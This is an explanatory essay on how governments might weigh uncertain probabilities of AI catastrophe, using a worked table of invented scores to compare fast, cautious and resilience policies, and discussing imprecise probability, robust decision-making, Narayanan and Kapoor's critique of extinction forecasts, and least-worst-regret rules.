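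Suppose a government has to choose between a fast policy, which lets companies release AI systems when they like, and a cautious one, which makes them wait for safety tests. Each row of the table assumes that the fast policy would lead to one of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, and gives an invented score for how much better the cautious policy would turn out. The +40 for Paperclipalypse could mean that the cautious policy has a 40% chance of preventing a loss of 100 points.

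| World under the fast policy | Credence | Advantage of the cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 10% | −1 |
| Futurama | 35% | −2 |
| AI-Dystopia | 20% | +5 |
| Singularia | 35% − *p* | −6 |
| Paperclipalypse | *p* | +40 |

The government's advisers agree on the first three credences but not on how to divide the remaining 35% between Singularia and Paperclipalypse. If the chance of Paperclipalypse is *p*, the average advantage of caution is

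0.10 × (−1) + 0.35 × (−2) + 0.20 × 5 + (0.35 − *p*) × (−6) + *p* × 40 = 46*p* − 1.9.

This is zero when *p* is 1.9/46, or about 4.1%. The cautious policy is better if *p* is higher than that, and the fast policy is better if it is lower. Two advisers who put *p* at 10% and 30% therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both would recommend caution. The government only needs to judge whether *p* is above or below 4.1%.

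That judgement can still be hard. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of near-extinction by 2050 at 0.03%, and the median AI expert put it at 1.1%. Forecasters on Metaculus later gave Paperclipalypse a 16.5% chance. If they all accepted everything else in the table, the superforecaster and the expert would choose the fast policy, while the Metaculus forecasters would choose caution.

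The threshold also depends on the scores. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might replace +40 with +400, which lowers the threshold to about 0.5%. Someone who thinks safety tests would entrench a few large companies might change the score for AI-Dystopia from +5 to −5, which raises the threshold to 8.5%. If caution made extinction more likely, the last score would be negative and no value of *p* would justify the cautious policy.

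So the claim that every choice implies a probability is only partly right, because a choice also depends on how the outcomes are scored. A minister who picks the fast policy may believe that extinction is very unlikely, or may put it at 10% and think that safety tests would do little to prevent it. If the score in the last row is +10, the threshold is about 12%, so the fast policy is the better choice for someone who says 10%. Observers can't tell from the choice alone which of these the minister believes. This is a reason to publish both the credences and the scores, so that critics can see which to attack. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions because they have different values, options and tolerance for risk.

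A published forecast may also be the wrong number to put in the table. A reader of an essay on AI forecasts gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If people would certainly deflect it, the chance of an impact is near zero, but only because someone will deflect it. The 16.5% on Metaculus likewise depends on what the forecasters expect governments to do about AI, whereas the table should show the chance under the fast policy. The reader doubted that anyone could define a future without safety measures, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Comparing two specific policies avoids that difficulty, though few surveys have asked such questions.

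Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason officials make little use of forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help someone decide what to do unless they also know how each option would change that chance.

### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians think a single probability is too precise when the evidence is weak. They represent a person's opinion by a set of probabilities, often a range such as 1% to 10%, and call this *imprecise probability*.

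Someone who has watched an ordinary coin land a thousand times can give heads a 50% chance. They might also say 50% for a badly bent coin that nobody has tossed, because they don't know which way it is bent. With ranges, they could say 49% to 51% for the ordinary coin and 20% to 80% for the bent one. The wider range reflects how little they know about the bent coin, and it should narrow as they watch it land.

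A range of 5% to 15% for Paperclipalypse is as useful for choosing a policy as a single number, because caution is the better policy at every value in it. With a range of 1% to 10%, caution's average advantage runs from −1.4 to +2.7 points, so the better policy depends on which value in the range is used. One decision rule then permits either policy. Under another, the government judges each policy by the most pessimistic credence in the range, which favours caution here. Choosing between these rules means choosing how much risk to take, which evidence about AI can't determine.

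The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. A forecaster who can't explain why they chose 4% rather than 5% as a single estimate may be no better able to explain why they chose 1% rather than 0.5% as one end of a range.

Probability ranges can even lead people to refuse a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone puts the probability of a claim between 10% and 90% and is offered two bets. The first wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Each bet loses money on average at some probabilities in that range, so a careful person might refuse both. But anyone who took both would gain $5 whether or not the claim was true. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, which works if the person knows that both will be offered.

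Complete ignorance causes a different problem. If a person's set contains every credence above 0% and below 100%, then however much evidence the person gets, some of those credences will be too close to 0% to rise much, and others too close to 100% to fall much. The range therefore stays just as wide. A useful range has to exclude some extreme credences from the start, and the person needs a reason for excluding them.

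An alternative is to spread belief over several probabilities and take the average. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of Paperclipalypse is equally likely to be 0.01%, 1% or 20%, depending on facts she doesn't know. Her middle value is 1% but her average is 7%, and the threshold of 4.1% lies between them. For a decision based on average results, 7% is the right figure, although many people would say 1% better describes her belief. If a survey asks for only one number, readers can't tell whether a respondent gave the middle value or the average.

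### Planning under deep uncertainty

Lempert and colleagues use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. AI seems to meet all three conditions. Experts disagree about how much faster AI research could become if AI did the work, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether a comfortable life under machine rule would be a good outcome.

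The usual approach, which Lempert and colleagues call *predict-then-act*, starts with probabilities and uses them to rank policies. They warn that under deep uncertainty, officials tend to believe whichever experts' probabilities fit their own values and priorities. Analysts may also think their job is to reduce uncertainty, and so understate it or focus on the parts they can measure.

One alternative to starting with probabilities is to start with the policies. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes presented a computer-based version of this approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND book. Analysts test each policy in many simulated futures, sometimes many thousands, with different assumptions about how the world works. They separate the cases where the policy does well from those where it does badly, then look for what the bad cases have in common. That may suggest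 a cheap addition to the policy that would protect against them. The aim is a *robust* policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

Analysts introduce a few probabilities at the end. In a climate study that Lempert and colleagues use as an example, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on two uncertainties, the severity of future climate damage and the variability of the climate. The analysts then worked out how likely severe damage and high variability would have to be before another policy became better. The 4.1% figure is a simple version of such a threshold.

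A probability used this way can summarize how a decision depends on beliefs, without being a claim about the world. Lempert and colleagues distinguish such summaries from factual statements, like the statement that one level of warming is less likely than another. "Caution is better for anyone who puts Paperclipalypse above 4.1%" is a summary of this kind, and people with very different estimates of the chance of extinction can all accept it.

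The method still relies on personal judgement. Analysts choose the models, the range of each input and the policies to compare, and a policy that looks robust may fail in a future nobody simulated. Lempert and colleagues admit this and say their approach is in some ways more subjective than predict-then-act, because officials have to decide openly which futures they will remain exposed to. They also accept that predict-then-act is probably better when science can define the problem well or when few options protect against several dangers at once.

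Sarma and colleagues apply much the same thinking to AI. They recommend treating artificial general intelligence the way defence planners treat a conflict over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that conflict without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would take a long time to prepare for. Yet a ministry with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on AI and how much on Taiwan, and it probably spends nothing on threats it considers far-fetched. Calling a scenario plausible already involves a rough judgement of how likely it is.

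### The case against extinction estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar cases, deriving it from a reliable theory or pointing to a good forecasting record, and they think all three fail for extinction caused by AI. They accept that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind if companies or academics forecast extinction.

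Car insurers estimate risk by counting similar cases. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, which is good enough for setting prices. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these provides evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

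Astronomers can use theory to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, even though nobody has recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable law relates the power of an AI system to the chance that its developers lose control of it.

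That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on events less likely than that, which are 1% of the total if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On those events, their logarithmic scores differ by about 0.01 on average, so the average gap over all events is around 0.0001. Luck affects the average score much more, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Showing reliably which forecaster is better would therefore take on the order of 100 million forecasts, or a trillion with the Brier score.

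This calculation overstates the difficulty, because it mixes the rare events with all the others. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were correct, the chance that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred questions about rare events could expose a gross overestimate. The lack of similar cases is a more serious objection, because a person who is good at forecasting rare floods may still know nothing about superintelligent AI.

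Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People may become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to make the case. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it doesn't make low estimates more accurate than high ones.

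Their argument about legitimacy would hold even if the numbers were right. A democratic government owes an explanation to the people it restricts, such as developers who can no longer release their models for anyone to download, and a forecaster's estimate of 5% isn't an explanation. They have no such objection to forecasts of milestones such as job losses or military spending on AI, where forecasters can build up a track record and the policies at stake are less drastic.

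### Replies to the critique

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if estimates of that risk are worthless, it is hard to see how anyone can know this. A reader pointed out the inconsistency below the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

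Requiring every policy to pay off at negligible risk implicitly gives that case more weight than the others. In the table, the cautious policy loses by 1.9 points when the chance of Paperclipalypse is zero, so a government with this requirement would reject it even if the true chance were 20%, where caution wins by 7.3 points. Requiring every policy to pay off at high risk would be just as one-sided in the other direction.

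Other defenders of forecasting say that numbers make disagreements clearer and changes of opinion visible. In the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, commentators wrote that an attack probably wouldn't come, while President Biden called it a "distinct possibility". The forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. A change like that is harder to follow when forecasts are given in words. However, those forecasters could track troop movements and learned the outcome within weeks, so the case doesn't show that a number for extinction means as much.

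In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They call a risk *speculative* if more research might show that it was zero all along. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They put a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals in this category. They consider nuclear war different because its probability mostly reflects events nobody can foresee, and more research won't remove that uncertainty.

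The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, rejects this distinction between nuclear war and AI catastrophe in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that someone who knew the whole future would give each a probability of either 0% or 100%, and that everyone else has to argue from incomplete evidence. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 below 16% and a quarter put it above 40%. *AI as Normal Technology* itself treats the erosion of social trust as a serious concern, although there is no precise model of how AI might cause it. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than nuclear war, but considers this a difference of degree.

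The AI Futures Project also compares the dismissal of speculative risks to early reactions to COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described one camp that extrapolated the growth in cases and another that doubted the worst scenarios because the world seldom changes so fast. The second camp was wrong, although its general rule was sound. The AI Futures Project concludes that being very uncertain does not justify acting as if safety were certain.

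One pandemic, chosen in hindsight, can't show how often such alarms are justified, and the AI Futures Project mentions a false alarm too, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. The reply also exaggerates the position it opposes. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more research on AI risks, rather than government inaction. It calls many of these policies "no regret" because they help however AI develops.

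### Where robust policies run out

The two camps agree on much of this list. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), written by people from both sides, reports that their policy priorities for the next few years largely overlap, even though they expect opposite things in the long run. The AI Futures Project calls its opponents roughly 75% allies.

Suppose the worked example has a third option of this kind, a resilience policy that pays for better defences in hospitals, power grids and laboratories. Compared with the fast policy, it scores −0.5, −0.5, +3, −1 and +10 in the five worlds. With the same credences, its average advantage is 11*p* + 0.025, so it beats the fast policy on average even if the chance of Paperclipalypse is zero. It also loses by no more than one point in any world. A government could therefore adopt it without settling the argument about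 extinction.

A robust option such as the resilience policy makes it safer to leave the probability of extinction open. But the cautious policy, which demands a larger sacrifice, does better once the chance of Paperclipalypse exceeds 5.5%, so someone still has to judge whether extinction is that likely.

*AI as Normal Technology* faces the same difficulty with policies that help in one future and do harm in another. It argues that releasing powerful models openly would prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It recommends pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely soon or would arrive with enough warning to change course, and both are judgements about probability. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence much sooner and wants these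 trade-offs decided with the possibility of catastrophe in mind.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also argue that restrictions on advanced models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are close behind. They instead favor measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which help whether or not an attacker has used AI.

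A government can express a demand for stronger justification as a higher threshold. If it subtracts one point from the cautious policy's score in every world to account for limiting people's freedom, the chance of Paperclipalypse has to exceed 6.3% instead of 4.1% before the cautious policy beats the fast one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a number on that loss of freedom. Officials who can't might still agree that a threshold of 4.1% would be too low and 50% too high.

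The benefits of resilience are also uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on all of these. If the hospitals never get their new defences, the policy's scores in the example won't apply.

### Least worst regret

A government that refuses to use probabilities can still compare the fast and cautious policies by *regret*, meaning how much worse a policy turns out in a given world than the best available policy would have. The rule of *least worst regret* picks the policy whose largest regret across all the worlds is smallest.

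| World | Regret of the cautious policy | Regret of the fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 1 | 0 |
| Futurama | 2 | 0 |
| AI-Dystopia | 0 | 5 |
| Singularia | 6 | 0 |
| Paperclipalypse | 0 | 40 |
| **Largest regret** | **6** | **40** |

The rule selects the cautious policy. This has some appeal when nobody trusts the probabilities, because it protects the government from the error it would most regret. But the rule would select the same policy even if the chance of Paperclipalypse were one in a billion, when that policy would be worse by 1.9 points on average.

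Likelihood still influences the result through the choice of scenarios. If the government leaves out Paperclipalypse because it seems far-fetched, the fast policy's largest regret falls to 5, below the 6 for caution, and the recommendation reverses. It also reverses if the government adds a scenario in which caution lets a reckless rival build the first superintelligence, a loss of 50 points. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore determine the policy without stating how likely any of them is.

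Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which policy the rule selects. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme that scores 40 points better than the fast policy in Singularia, 60 points worse than caution in Paperclipalypse, and the same as the fast policy everywhere else. In Singularia, caution's regret rises from 6 to 46 and the fast policy's from 0 to 40. The largest regrets are now 46 for caution, 40 for the fast policy and 60 for the crash programme. The rule therefore switches from caution to the fast policy, even though neither has become better or worse.
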